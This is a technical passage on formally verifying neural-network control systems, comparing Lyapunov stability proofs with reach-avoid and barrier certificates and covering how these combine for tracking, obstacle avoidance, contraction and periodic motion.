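Under random noise, a reach-avoid proof can use a nonnegative function V of the state that decreases on average, even if it doesn't decrease at every step. Suppose runs start with |x| ≤ 1, the target is |x| ≤ 0.5, and |x| ≥ 10 is unsafe. If V decreases on average between the target and the unsafe set, is at most 1 at the start, and is at least 100 on the unsafe set, then a run reaches the target without entering the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/100, or 99 per cent.

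Neustroev and colleagues train a smooth network as V and divide the state space into boxes. They check the conditions with interval bounds and split any box where the bound on GV is too loose, which happens often because GV contains second derivatives. Their two test problems, a pendulum with a neural controller and a noisy process from financial mathematics, both have two state variables. Each verification took about 15 seconds on average for the pendulum and 21 seconds for the financial process.

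They also claim a lower bound on the probability that a run stays in the target forever. They use two lower levels α_S < β_S, with the set V ≤ β_S inside the target, and require V to decrease on average in the target wherever V exceeds α_S. The stated bound is 1 − α_S/β_S. In the example above, α_S = 0.01 and β_S = 0.25 would give a bound of 96 per cent.

That claim is too strong. With constant noise, the state in the example eventually leaves the target with probability 1, although this takes billions of time units on average. The supermartingale argument only limits the chance that a run leaves the target before it next returns to the set V ≤ α_S, and a run that continues forever has unlimited chances to leave. Neustroev and colleagues assume that the noise vanishes at an equilibrium inside the target, which excludes this example, but their own pendulum has constant noise. The bound on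 reaching the target safely doesn't depend on this step.

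## Can one kind of proof, or one tool, serve for both specifications?

The same software can check Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, but in general a proof of one specification doesn't prove the other. The main exception is that if a system reaches a bounded target, stays there, and would still do so under small disturbances, then some set inside the target is asymptotically stable.

### Proofs that don't carry over

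Asymptotic stability doesn't imply avoidance, because a run can cross the unsafe set on its way to the equilibrium. In the loop x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + y_k, y_{k+1} = 0.5y_k from the section on convergence, every run converges to the origin, and V = x² + 9y² at least halves at every step. But the run from (1, 1) goes to (1.5, 0.5), so if all states with x ≥ 1.4 are unsafe, it enters the unsafe set after one step.

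The Lyapunov function still proves avoidance for some starts. V is at least 1.96 everywhere on the unsafe set, so a run that starts with V below 1.96 never reaches it. This argument misses other safe starts because V contains no information about where the unsafe set is. For example, a run from (0.9, 0.4) is safe because x only falls, but V starts at 2.25.

The reverse does not hold either. System B satisfies its reach-avoid specification even if it hits a wall after reaching its target, and a vehicle that stays parked satisfies an avoid specification without ever reaching its target.

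### Simplified models

Engineers often verify a simpler system in place of the real one. They can justify this with a simulation relation, which pairs states of the two systems so that whenever the real system moves from one state to another, the simple system can move from any partner of the first state to some partner of the second. If every starting state of the real system has a partner among the simple system's starting states, and unsafe states have only unsafe partners, then a proof that the simple system avoids its unsafe states also covers the real one.

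Stability doesn't carry over in this way, even if the relation pairs states one to one and works in both directions. For example, suppose System A halves its state at every step, and the relation pairs each nonzero x with y = 1/x and pairs 0 with 0. Halving x doubles y, so the partner system is y_{k+1} = 2y_k. Reachability carries over exactly. System A takes [0.8, 1] to [0.1, 0.125] in three steps, and its partner takes the corresponding set [1, 1.25] to [8, 10]. But 0 is asymptotically stable in System A and unstable in its partner, because the pairing is discontinuous at 0 and matches states close to 0 with states far away.

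Cuijpers pointed out this problem in *On Bicontinuous Bisimulation and the Preservation of Stability* (2007) and added continuity conditions to the relation. Two conditions are enough to transfer stability from a simple model to the real system. States near the real equilibrium must have partners near the model's equilibrium, and any state with a partner near the model's equilibrium must be near the real one. If the model is stable, a run that starts near the real equilibrium then has a partner run that starts and stays near the model's equilibrium, so the real run also stays near its equilibrium.

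*Pre-orders for Reasoning about Stability* (Prabhakar, Dullerud and Viswanathan, 2012) showed that these conditions have to hold uniformly for a claim about the stability of a whole trajectory instead of a point. It also recast many classical stability proofs as simulation relations with a simple, obviously stable system. A Lyapunov function is one such relation, since it pairs each state x with the number V(x), which shrinks towards 0.

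A fixed grid, which many reach-avoid methods use, violates the continuity conditions. The cell that contains the equilibrium also contains states some distance away, and the simplified model does not distinguish between them. A proof on that model can show that runs end up in that cell, but not that they converge to the equilibrium.

### A car that can reach its target but not settle there

For some plants, a simple controller can perform a reach-avoid task, but no controller of the usual kind can stabilise the equilibrium. The standard example is the unicycle, a vehicle with position (x, y) and heading θ:

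ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω.

The commands are the speed v and the turning rate ω. The vehicle can drive forwards and backwards, but not sideways.

A continuous controller u = π(x) can make an equilibrium of a plant ẋ = f(x, u) asymptotically stable only if the plant meets a condition that Roger Brockett published in 1983. For every small enough velocity p, some state x and command u close to their equilibrium values must satisfy f(x, u) = p.

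The unicycle fails this condition at the origin with heading 0. Let p = (0, ε, 0), a slow sideways motion. The first equation requires v cos θ = 0, and cos θ isn't zero for headings near 0, so v = 0. But then ẏ is also 0 instead of ε. The condition also fails if speed is a state variable and the controller commands acceleration.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose a controller makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable. Then it has a Lyapunov function, and runs cross its small level sets inwards. Add a steady drift −p, weak enough that runs still cross one of these level sets inwards. The region inside that level set has no holes, and a continuous vector field that traps all runs in such a region must have an equilibrium there. At that equilibrium the plant cancels the drift, so f(x, u) = p. For the unicycle, the drift acts like a steady side wind, and a vehicle that points roughly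 forwards can't stand still in it.

The closed-loop competition's unicycle benchmark requires much less than stability. The car only has to enter its target within ten seconds and need not stay there. Tools can verify that it enters the target in time.

Brockett's theorem also doesn't apply directly to this benchmark, because it concerns controllers whose command depends on the present state, whereas the benchmark's controller holds each command until the next sample. But a similar argument applies to the map from one sample to the next. If the controller is continuous, some state near the origin would have to move by exactly p in one control period. This is impossible, because the vehicle must hold a turning rate of zero to end the period with its heading unchanged. It then moves in a straight line along its heading and can't end up directly to one side. Stabilising the unicycle therefore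 takes a discontinuous or time-varying controller, such as one that drives back and forth as in parallel parking.

### Why obstacles rule out global stability

Obstacles cause a similar problem even for a vehicle that can move in any direction. Suppose the vehicle moves in a plane with a disc-shaped obstacle and a target point outside the disc. Suppose also that a continuous controller makes the target asymptotically stable and brings the vehicle to it from every starting point outside the disc, without touching the disc.

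A ring of starting points around the disc-shaped obstacle remains a closed loop as the runs move, because nearby starts have nearby runs. Eventually the whole loop lies close to the target, where it can shrink to a point. The loop would then have shrunk to a point without crossing the obstacle it surrounded, which is impossible. In three dimensions, the same argument works with a sphere of starting points.

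Every such controller therefore fails from some starting states. Lanza and Braun (2024), in *Lyapunov based dynamic controller designs for reach-and-avoid problems*, give a controller for which these states are easy to identify. It steers a point towards the target at a speed of 1, except close to the target. Within a radius λ of the obstacle's centre, it gradually removes the part of the velocity that points at the obstacle, and at a smaller radius Δ only the sideways part remains. They prove that the point never enters the circle of radius Δ. It also reaches the target in finite time, unless it starts directly behind the obstacle.

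For example, let the target be the origin and the obstacle's centre (5, 0), with Δ = 1 and λ = 2. From (10, 0), the point moves to (7, 0) in three time units. Its velocity there has no sideways part, so it only slows down, and its distance to (6, 0) shrinks like e^{−t}. The point stays safe but never reaches the target. If it starts at (10, 0.01) instead, it gets round the obstacle.

The bad starts form a single ray, which random tests would almost never hit. According to Lanza and Braun, work on artificial potential fields, an older family of controllers, generally leaves such sets out of the analysis. Lanza and Braun remove the bad starts with a switching rule, which makes the controller discontinuous.

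Networks with ReLU or tanh activations are continuous, so they have the same limitation if they compute the command from the state alone. A reach-avoid proof is still possible for a box of starting states on one side of the obstacle, because such a box contains no ring around the obstacle. The conflict arises only when the controller has to succeed from everywhere.

An earlier certificate for proving stability and safety together used a single function that had to satisfy its conditions on the entire state space. Meng and colleagues note that these conditions force the unsafe set to be unbounded, which rules out ordinary obstacles. They also show that the function must be zero on the whole boundary of the unsafe set, so an engineer can't choose that set freely.

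### When reaching and staying imply stability

Meng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the function only on states from which runs succeed. They study systems ẋ = f(x) + d(t), where f is locally Lipschitz and the disturbance d can vary in any way as long as its size never exceeds δ. The target Ω is closed and bounded, and the unsafe set is closed and doesn't overlap Ω.

Suppose that under every such disturbance, the system satisfies the reach-avoid-stay specification from an initial set W, with a common arrival time T. Then Ω contains a closed set A that is asymptotically stable under disturbances up to any smaller size δ′ < δ. Under these smaller disturbances, every run from W stays safe and converges to A.

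A is the set of states in Ω from which no disturbance up to δ can ever push the system out of Ω. It isn't empty, because every run from W is in A after time T.

The proof that A is stable uses the spare disturbance δ − δ′. Suppose a run under the smaller disturbance starts within a distance r of A but is outside A at some time t ≥ 1. A second run can start at a point of A within r of the first one's start, with its disturbances chosen so that the gap between the two closes steadily and reaches zero at time t. Closing the gap takes an extra disturbance of at most r. Because the two runs are at different states, f also moves them differently, and correcting for this takes at most Lr more, where L is a Lipschitz constant of f in this region. If r(1 + L) ≤ δ − δ′, the second run is possible under disturbances up to δ. But it starts in A and ends outside it, which contradicts the definition of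 A. So every run that starts within r of A is in A from time 1 on.

Once A is stable, a single smooth function V serves as both a Lyapunov function, which proves stability, and a barrier, which proves safety. V is zero on A and positive elsewhere, and it satisfies V̇ ≤ −V under every allowed disturbance. Its domain D contains A and W but no unsafe states, and V grows without limit towards the edge of D. Since V never rises along a run, no run from W can reach that edge.

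The system ẋ = −x + x³, with all states |x| ≥ 1 unsafe and no disturbance, has the Lyapunov-barrier function

V(x) = x²/(1 − x²).

V is zero at 0, tends to infinity at both −1 and 1, and satisfies V̇ = −2V. This proves that every run starting strictly between −1 and 1 converges to 0 and stays safe. No larger domain is possible here. Meng and colleagues prove that the domain D can always be the set of all starts from which runs converge safely.

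The reverse direction also holds. If A is asymptotically stable and all runs from a closed and bounded set W converge to A safely, the system satisfies a reach-avoid-stay specification whose target is A enlarged by any ε > 0.

This equivalence applies to the set A, which may not be the equilibrium an engineer cares about. In the earlier system ẋ = −x + 0.02 tanh(100x), runs from [−1, 1] enter the target [−0.04, 0.04] and stay there, even under disturbances of size 0.01. Here A is the whole target, which is asymptotically stable even though the equilibrium at 0 is unstable.

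### What the theorem doesn't cover

Meng and colleagues give an example in which A is not stable under the full disturbance δ. The system is ẋ = −x + x² + d with δ = 0.25. Runs start in W = [−1, −0.9], the target is [−0.25, 0.5], and all states from 0.6 upwards are unsafe. With d fixed at 0.25, the equation becomes ẋ = (x − 0.5)². Runs from W approach 0.5 from below but never pass it, so they satisfy the specification. A is the interval from about −0.207 to 0.5. But a run that starts even slightly above 0.5 grows past 0.6 towards infinity, so A is not stable. With disturbances of at most 0.24, x falls everywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a run that starts just above 0.5 returns to A.

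The theorem also gives no method for finding V. It only guarantees that V exists, so an engineer who has verified a reach-avoid-stay specification by other means doesn't get a Lyapunov function from it. A version of the theorem for choosing a controller assumes that some Lipschitz continuous controller already achieves the specification, but no such controller exists for a global task with an obstacle.

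Avoidance alone generally falls outside the theorem because safe runs need not stay in a bounded region. If ẋ = 1 and states x ≤ −1 are unsafe, runs starting in [0, 1] are safe even under disturbances of size 0.5, but they leave every bounded set. If safe runs do stay in a bounded region and keep some distance from the unsafe set, one can use that region as the target and apply the theorem with T = 0. But A may then be the whole region, in which case the theorem adds little to the avoidance claim.

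Reaching without staying also falls outside it. All runs of ẋ = 1 pass through the target [5, 6] and leave it. The system cannot stay in the target from any state there, so A is empty.

A sampled controller doesn't fit the form ẋ = f(x) + d(t), because its command jumps at each sample. *Lyapunov-Barrier Characterization of Robust Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications for Hybrid Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2022) extends the result to systems that mix continuous motion with jumps. The extension requires the starting and target sets to be closed and bounded, and the rules for motion and jumps to be locally Lipschitz. A smooth plant with a ReLU controller meets the Lipschitz condition, but a collision avoidance system that picks from a few fixed commands doesn't, because two almost identical states can produce different commands.

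The equivalence mostly fails under random noise. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Probabilistic Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications using Stochastic Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Meng and Liu, 2022) shows that a stochastic version of the function is enough to prove the specification, in a setting that includes an equilibrium where the noise vanishes. In their work on hybrid systems, Meng and Liu add that the converse may fail unless the required probability is one. A specification with probability 0.9 allows a tenth of the runs to leave the target permanently. Stability in probability is stricter, because the chance of leaving any given neighbourhood must shrink to zero as the starting state approaches the stable set.

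### One engine, several theorems

The case for a common tool is stronger than for a common proof. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN for reachable sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions, and write that changing from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually takes only a few lines of code.

The table compares four of these queries. The tutorial's barrier function h has the opposite sign to the previous section's barrier certificate B, so a state is safe when h ≥ 0.

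| Query | What the verifier checks | Where it checks | Why this covers the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable set, discrete time | Bounds on the next state g(x) | The current enclosure | The new enclosure becomes the domain of the next check, up to the time limit |
| Lyapunov, continuous time | V̇ ≤ −κV | States in the box with V between c_1 and c_2 | V can't rise past c_2, and the velocity points inwards where this set meets the faces of the box |
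| Barrier, continuous time | ḣ ≥ −αh | States with h ≥ 0, all of which lie in the box | A run that starts with h > 0 has h ≥ h(x_0)e^{−αt}, which never reaches zero |
| Contraction, discrete time | Two nearby states move closer together, in a suitable measure of distance | Pairs of states in an invariant set | A separate proof has already shown that runs stay in the set |

The Lyapunov and barrier inequalities look similar but behave differently at an equilibrium. The Lyapunov condition has no margin there, whereas the barrier condition becomes 0 ≥ −αh, which holds with a margin of αh if the equilibrium is inside the safe set. The barrier condition is tight only at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, and a better controller can often create a margin there by steering inwards. The contraction condition loses its margin at every state, as the Lyapunov condition does at the equilibrium, because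 the distance between two states is zero when they coincide. It also doubles the number of variables, because the verifier has to check pairs of states.

The engine proves only the formula. The user must supply the theorem that connects the formula to the runs, which is easy to get wrong. Meng and colleagues also state their result with two functions, a Lyapunov function V and a barrier function B, on an open domain D. B must be nonnegative on the starting states, negative on the unsafe set, and never decrease along a run in D. But the stated conditions don't prevent a run from leaving D.

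Take again the system ẋ = −x + 2y, ẏ = −y with V = x² + 9y². Let D be the interior of the box where |x| and |y| are at most 1, and let all states with x ≥ 1.05 be unsafe. V meets its conditions. B can be 1 throughout D, because the unsafe states lie outside D, where B isn't defined, and so impose no condition on B. A verifier could correctly confirm every inequality, yet the run from (0.9, 0.9) leaves the box and reaches x = 1.09, which is unsafe. The single-function version avoids this error because its V grows without limit at the edge of D.

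The tutorial also contains a barrier query that checks whether some permitted command at each state satisfies the barrier inequality. If the commands enter the plant's equations linearly, checking the corners of the set of permitted commands is enough. The query doesn't involve the learned controller, so a successful check shows that a safe command always exists, but not that the network will choose one.

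Edwards and colleagues instead verify the closed loop with a specific controller. Their tool, Fossil 2.0, covers seven specifications, which they classify by whether runs must avoid a set, arrive somewhere, or remain there. It uses counterexample-guided training with an SMT solver as the verifier. Every condition is an inequality on a function or its rate of change over some set, so one training procedure works for all seven.

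The tool reuses certificates as parts of larger proofs. To prove that runs reach a goal set and then remain in a larger final set, it combines a reach-while-avoid certificate with a barrier certificate. The barrier's initial set is the goal, and its "unsafe" set is the boundary of the final set. For stability with avoidance, it uses a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate. One function could prove both properties, but Edwards and colleagues find two separate functions easier to train.

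Stability still needs special treatment in this framework. When dReal checks a Lyapunov condition, it leaves out a small region around the equilibrium, an exception that reach-while-avoid certificates don't need.

The two specifications also overlap somewhat in training. The goal set of a reach-avoid task often contains an equilibrium. Although the specification doesn't require convergence to a point, an extra training term rewards the controller for pointing the system's velocity towards that equilibrium. On six tasks that required runs to reach a set, this term raised the success rate from 80 to 96.7 per cent and cut the average time of successful runs from 10.6 to 7.1 seconds.

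Across all the benchmarks, between half and all of the attempts on each problem succeeded, and average times ranged from 0.16 to 52 seconds. The stability problems had at most three state variables, while one avoidance problem had eight. Almost all the trained controllers were linear, so although the results show that one framework can express many specifications, they don't show that it can verify large neural controllers. Edwards and colleagues suggest replacing the SMT solvers with Marabou or bound propagation to handle more state variables.

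## What suits tasks that mix the two or fit neither?

A drone may have to fly to a landing pad and then hover over it, and a car may have to follow another car that never stops. Tasks like these usually need a stability proof combined with a reach-avoid proof, or a change of coordinates that turns them into a standard problem of either type.

### Reaching a region and then settling

Suppose every run from an initial set X_0 must converge to an equilibrium, but nobody can find a Lyapunov function that covers all of X_0. The proof can then have two parts:

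1. Prove that a set R around the equilibrium is forward invariant and that every run inside it converges.
2. Compute reachable sets from X_0 until one of them lies entirely inside R.

For example, if System A's command is limited to at most 1 in either direction, the limit has no effect for |x| ≤ 2. The state still halves at every step there, so V(x) = x² proves convergence from R = [−2, 2]. Beyond 2, the state moves towards zero by 1 per step. From X_0 = [5, 6], the reachable sets are [4, 5], [3, 4], [2, 3] and [1, 2]. The last one lies inside R, so every run from X_0 converges. The joined proof covers unlimited time because the reachable sets cover the first four steps and the Lyapunov function covers all later ones.

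The whole enclosure must fit inside R, because a run that reaches any part outside R might never converge. If the task has an unsafe set, R must also be free of unsafe states. The Lyapunov proof and the reachable-set calculation must describe the same closed loop. For example, the first section's plant ẋ = u with u = −0.5x converges if the controller acts continuously, but not if a computer holds each command for 5 time units. A Lyapunov proof for the continuous loop therefore can't be combined with a reachable-set calculation for the sampled one.

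Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, gave an early proof of this kind for linear plants and ReLU networks. They use the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear on any region where the same neurons stay active. If the equilibrium lies inside such a region and the network's command at the equilibrium is zero, the loop near it is x_{k+1} = Mx_k for a fixed matrix M. Runs that stay in the region converge if all eigenvalues of M have magnitude below 1. With this method, no verifier has to bound a Lyapunov function at the equilibrium, where the margin vanishes.

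A trained network rarely meets these conditions by itself. Karg and Lucia therefore make the smallest change to its last layer that makes the network match a linear-quadratic regulator near the equilibrium. This can change the network's commands everywhere, so the reachable sets must be computed for the adjusted network.

Their example has two state variables and a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons. They call the plant a double integrator, but the printed matrices describe an oscillator whose state circles the origin forever without control. They first prove that the starting set is forward invariant, so the position and velocity always stay within their limits. They then use mixed-integer programming to show that after six steps every run is inside an invariant region where the controller is linear. With the printed feedback gains, both eigenvalues of M have magnitude 0.43, so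 convergence near the equilibrium is fast.

This method doesn't apply to System A because both its neurons switch at exactly 0. The region where neither switches is the single point 0, and no reachable interval fits into it. The same problem affects any ReLU network without constant terms, because all its kinks pass through the origin. Karg and Lucia note that such networks always give a zero command at the equilibrium, but the linear region doesn't surround the equilibrium.

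Under random noise, each part of the proof gives a probability. Su, De Sterck and Liu study plants whose noise vanishes at the equilibrium in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025). If the Lyapunov function V falls on average by at least a fixed rate wherever it lies between c_1 and c_2, then with probability at least 1 − V(x_0)/c_2, a run from x_0 enters the set where V < c_1 before it leaves the set where V < c_2. If this bound is 90 per cent, and a second function proves that runs from every state in the inner set converge with probability at least 95 per cent, the joined proof guarantees convergence with probability at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent.

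The second function is necessary. The theorem's printed conclusion also includes the run staying in the outer set forever, but the conditions don't restrict what happens inside the inner set, so runs may keep leaving the inner set until they also leave the outer one.

### Converging while avoiding obstacles

A controller may have to bring a system to an equilibrium without ever entering an unsafe set. The safe region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it succeeds. With X as the set of safe states and the equilibrium at 0, it is

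{ x_0 : x_k is in X at every step k, and x_k → 0 }.

This set can have a complicated shape even for a simple loop. Suppose the states from 0.4 to 0.6 are unsafe for System A. A run from 1 is unsafe because it goes to 0.5, while a run from 0.7 is safe because it goes to 0.35. The unsafe starts are [0.4, 0.6], [0.8, 1.2], [1.6, 2.4] and so on, with safe starts in the gaps between them. But these gaps are safe only in the discrete-time model. If the real machine moves smoothly between samples, it passes through the unsafe states on its way from 0.7 to 0.35.

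Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, describe this region with a version of Zubov's equation. For every step of a run, they take the squared distance from the equilibrium and multiply it by a penalty γ. The penalty is at least 1, grows without limit as the state approaches the unsafe set, and is infinite inside it. If S(x) is the sum of these terms over the whole run from x, then

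W(x) = 1 − exp(−S(x))

is less than 1 exactly on the safe region of attraction. For the closed loop x_{k+1} = g(x_k), W also satisfies

W(x) − W(g(x)) = ξ(x)(1 − W(g(x))), with ξ(x) = 1 − exp(−γ(x)‖x‖²).

At an unsafe state, ξ is 1, so the equation gives W(x) = 1. It also gives W(x) = 1 if the next state has W = 1, so every state that leads to an unsafe one gets the value 1.

A neural network W_N trained on this equation only approximates W, so its sublevel sets need a separate proof. Serry and colleagues start with a quadratic function V_P from the linearised equations. A calculation by hand gives a level c_1 below which all runs converge safely. A verifier then raises the level to c_2 by checking that V_P falls, and that the state is safe, wherever V_P lies between c_1 and c_2. To extend the proof to the network, the verifier checks three more conditions, for two levels w_1 < w_2:

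- Wherever W_N ≤ w_1, V_P ≤ c_2.
- Wherever V_P ≤ c_2, W_N ≤ w_2.
- Wherever W_N lies between w_1 and w_2, the state is safe, the next state is in the box under study, and W_N falls by at least a fixed amount.

The third condition ensures that a run starting with W_N ≤ w_2 reaches W_N ≤ w_1, if it doesn't start there. The first condition then puts the run inside the ellipse V_P ≤ c_2, where the quadratic function guarantees that it converges. The second condition places this ellipse inside the larger set W_N ≤ w_2, so the run can't leave that set after the handover.

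| System | State variables | Obstacles | c_1 | c_2 | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | one disc, radius 0.25 | 1.78 | 11.14 | 402 s | 358 s |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | two discs, radius 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 3,491 s | 295 s |
| Two-generator power system | 4 | none | 1.34 | 140.6 | no answer in 7 days | verified, no time given |

The times are for checking the conditions on the network. Most of α,β-CROWN's time in the first two rows came from restarting the tool for each new guess at the levels.

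In both examples with obstacles, c_2 is the level at which the ellipse first touches an obstacle, as one can check from the printed formulas for V_P. A larger ellipse would therefore contain unsafe states. A region defined by the learned function can curve around the obstacle, and Serry and colleagues report larger regions with it in both examples.

None of these systems has a neural controller. The network serves only as the Lyapunov function, although the same conditions apply to a loop that contains a controller. The proofs cover only the discrete-time models. Near its obstacle, a disc 0.5 wide, the Van der Pol state moves roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per step. That is too little to jump over the disc, but the state could cross the disc's edge between two steps, to a depth of about 0.02. Serry and colleagues left disturbances to future work, and *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time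 Systems* (2026) extends the approach to robust regions.

### Following a moving reference

A car driving along a road never comes to rest, but its distance from the centre of the lane can settle at zero. The usual approach is to replace the state x_k with the error e_k = x_k − r_k, where r_k is the reference at step k, and prove that e = 0 is stable. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, for example, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) computed regions of attraction for a neural controller of a vehicle's lateral motion.

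The error has an equilibrium at zero only if the plant can follow the reference and the controller, at zero error, gives the command that keeps the error there. Suppose the plant is x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k and the reference advances by 0.2 per step. With u_k = −0.5e_k, the error follows e_{k+1} = 0.5e_k − 0.2 and settles at −0.4, so the plant stays behind the reference. Adding 0.2 to the command removes the lag, and the error then halves at every step. If the controller can't predict the reference, but the reference is known to move by at most 0.2 per step, one can prove only practical stability, with errors that end up no larger than about 0.4.

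For a nonlinear plant, the next error usually depends on the reference r_k as well as the current error e_k, so a verifier has to treat r_k as an extra variable and prove the decrease for all possible values of r_k.

Changing to error coordinates also makes fixed obstacles move, since a wall at x = 5 lies at e = 5 − r_k, which changes with r_k. Lanza and Braun handle this by splitting the task between two layers. In the first, a virtual point moves to the target and stays at least r + δ from the centre of each obstacle of radius r. In the second, a controller makes the real system follow this point, and a Lyapunov function guarantees that the distance between them stays below δ. The real system therefore always stays more than r from the obstacle's centre. Both controllers are designed by hand, but a learned tracking controller could replace the second one if someone proved the same error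 bound for it.

If the task ends after N steps, the error doesn't need to converge. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, plan a path to a target and compute a safe set around each point. From every state in one set, some permitted command leads into the next set whatever the disturbance. A network takes the error as its input, and its design guarantees that it outputs the planned command when the error is zero. They train it to steer the system towards the centre of the next set.

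The sets prove that a suitable command exists, but not that the network chooses it. Xu and colleagues therefore use conformal prediction, which uses random test runs to estimate how far a new run of the same kind may stray. The resulting guarantee is statistical and allows a small share of runs to fail. A proof would require a reachable-set calculation with the trained network in the loop.

### Following another vehicle

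For two vehicles, the natural coordinates are their relative position and velocity, which work well for spacecraft docking. Sasaki and colleagues' equations for that benchmark contain only these coordinates and the thrust, even though both craft are orbiting the Earth. The target craft sits at the origin, which is an equilibrium at zero thrust.

The adaptive cruise control benchmark is less convenient. Each car has an air-drag term of 0.0001 times its squared speed, so the difference between the two drag terms is

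0.0001(v_lead − v_ego)(v_lead + v_ego),

where v_ego is the speed of the following car. The second bracket isn't a relative quantity. With the lead car 2 units faster, the difference is 0.0124 at speeds of 32 and 30, but 0.0044 at 12 and 10. The gap and the relative speed therefore don't determine their own future, and the model has to keep the speed of one car as an additional state. It needs the following car's speed anyway, because the network takes it as an input and the required gap, 10 + 1.4v_ego, depends on it.

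This task also has an equilibrium only for some lead-car speeds. The following car's set speed is 30. If the lead car drives steadily at 25, the following car can settle at 25 with any constant gap of at least 45. If the lead car drives at 35, the following car settles at 30 and the gap grows forever. The safety rule makes sense in both cases, but a stability specification for the gap makes sense only in the first.

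The benchmark tests only the safety rule, during the five seconds after the lead car starts to brake. A car that kept its initial speed would satisfy the rule for that long. According to the benchmark's equations, the gap after five seconds would be about 67 in the worst case, and the rule requires about 52. The car would break the rule less than two seconds later. The verified result therefore doesn't show that the controller can follow a braking car safely for longer than five seconds.

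### Runs that approach each other

Sometimes the engineer wants all runs to converge to the same behavior but doesn't know in advance what that behavior is. A discrete-time loop x_{k+1} = g(x_k) is contracting on a forward invariant set if, at every step, the distance between any two runs in the set is multiplied by at most a fixed factor λ < 1. The distance may be weighted, ‖x − z‖_P = √((x − z)ᵀP(x − z)), where P is a positive definite matrix.

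A verifier could compare pairs of states directly, but the inequality has no margin when the two states coincide. For a smooth loop on a convex set, it is better to check the slopes. Let J(x) be the matrix of slopes of g at x. The loop is contracting if

(J(x)v)ᵀP(J(x)v) ≤ λ²vᵀPv

for every state x in the set and every direction v of length 1. The vector v represents a small difference between two runs, and J(x)v is that difference one step later. Because v has a fixed length, the condition can hold with a margin at every state, including an equilibrium. The set must be convex so that the straight line between any two states stays inside it.

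A loop can be contracting with one P but not with another. In the earlier loop x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + y_k, y_{k+1} = 0.5y_k, two runs that differ by (1, 1) differ by (1.5, 0.5) one step later, so their ordinary distance grows. Because the loop is linear, the difference between two runs obeys the same equations as the state, and under those equations x² + 9y² falls by at least half at every step. The loop is therefore contracting with P = diag(1, 9) and λ² = 0.5.

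With a single state variable and P = 1, the condition is just |g′(x)| ≤ λ. Consider

x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 0.1 sin(x_k) + d_k,

where d_k is an outside influence that changes from step to step. The slope always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so two runs that start 4 apart are within 0.025 of each other after ten steps, provided both receive the same d_k. If d_k keeps changing, there is no equilibrium and hence no ordinary stability claim. If d_k is constant, contraction implies that there is exactly one equilibrium and that every run converges to it, so nobody has to find it first.

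System B, the vehicle that passes an obstacle, is not contracting. Two runs that start at x = 0 with lateral positions 0.4 apart always have the same x, so both make the same sideways moves and stay 0.4 apart. The difference between them is the same vector at every step, so its length is constant for every choice of P. Both runs still clear the obstacle. Contraction would be a sensible requirement only if the runs also had to end in the same lane.

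Contraction alone doesn't prove safety, because all the runs may converge towards a path that goes through a wall. But it can extend a safety result from one run to a whole set of starting points. System A contracts with λ = 0.5, and its run from 0.9 reaches 0.05625 after four steps. Runs that start within 0.1 of 0.9 must then be within 0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.00625 of that value, which gives the exact reachable set at step four, [0.05, 0.0625].

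### Walking and other periodic motion

A walking robot repeats its movements without coming to rest. The states it passes through in one cycle form a closed curve, and the natural requirement is that this curve be asymptotically stable as a set. After a small push, the robot should return to the same gait, but it may be at a different point in its stride than if it had not been pushed.

A simple example in polar coordinates is the system ṙ = r(1 − r), θ̇ = 1, which goes round the circle r = 1 forever. The function V = (r − 1)² is zero on the circle and satisfies V̇ = −2rV. For r between 0.5 and 1.5, this is at most −V, so every run that starts there approaches the circle. But the system isn't contracting, because two runs that start on the circle a quarter turn apart stay a quarter turn apart.

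Another method is to sample the state only once per cycle, for instance whenever the left foot touches the ground. The return map takes the state at one footfall to the state at the next. A steady gait is an equilibrium of this map, so a discrete-time Lyapunov function can prove it stable. In the circle example, one turn takes 2π time units and multiplies a small error in r by about e^{−2π}, or 0.002.

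For a real robot, the return map usually has no formula, so the verifier has to enclose the motion over each stride, including the foot's impact with the ground, in reachable sets. The stability proof across strides therefore depends on a finite-time reachability proof within each stride. If the robot only has to stay upright on rough ground, its steps may all differ, and an avoid specification suits the task better than one that requires a stable gait.
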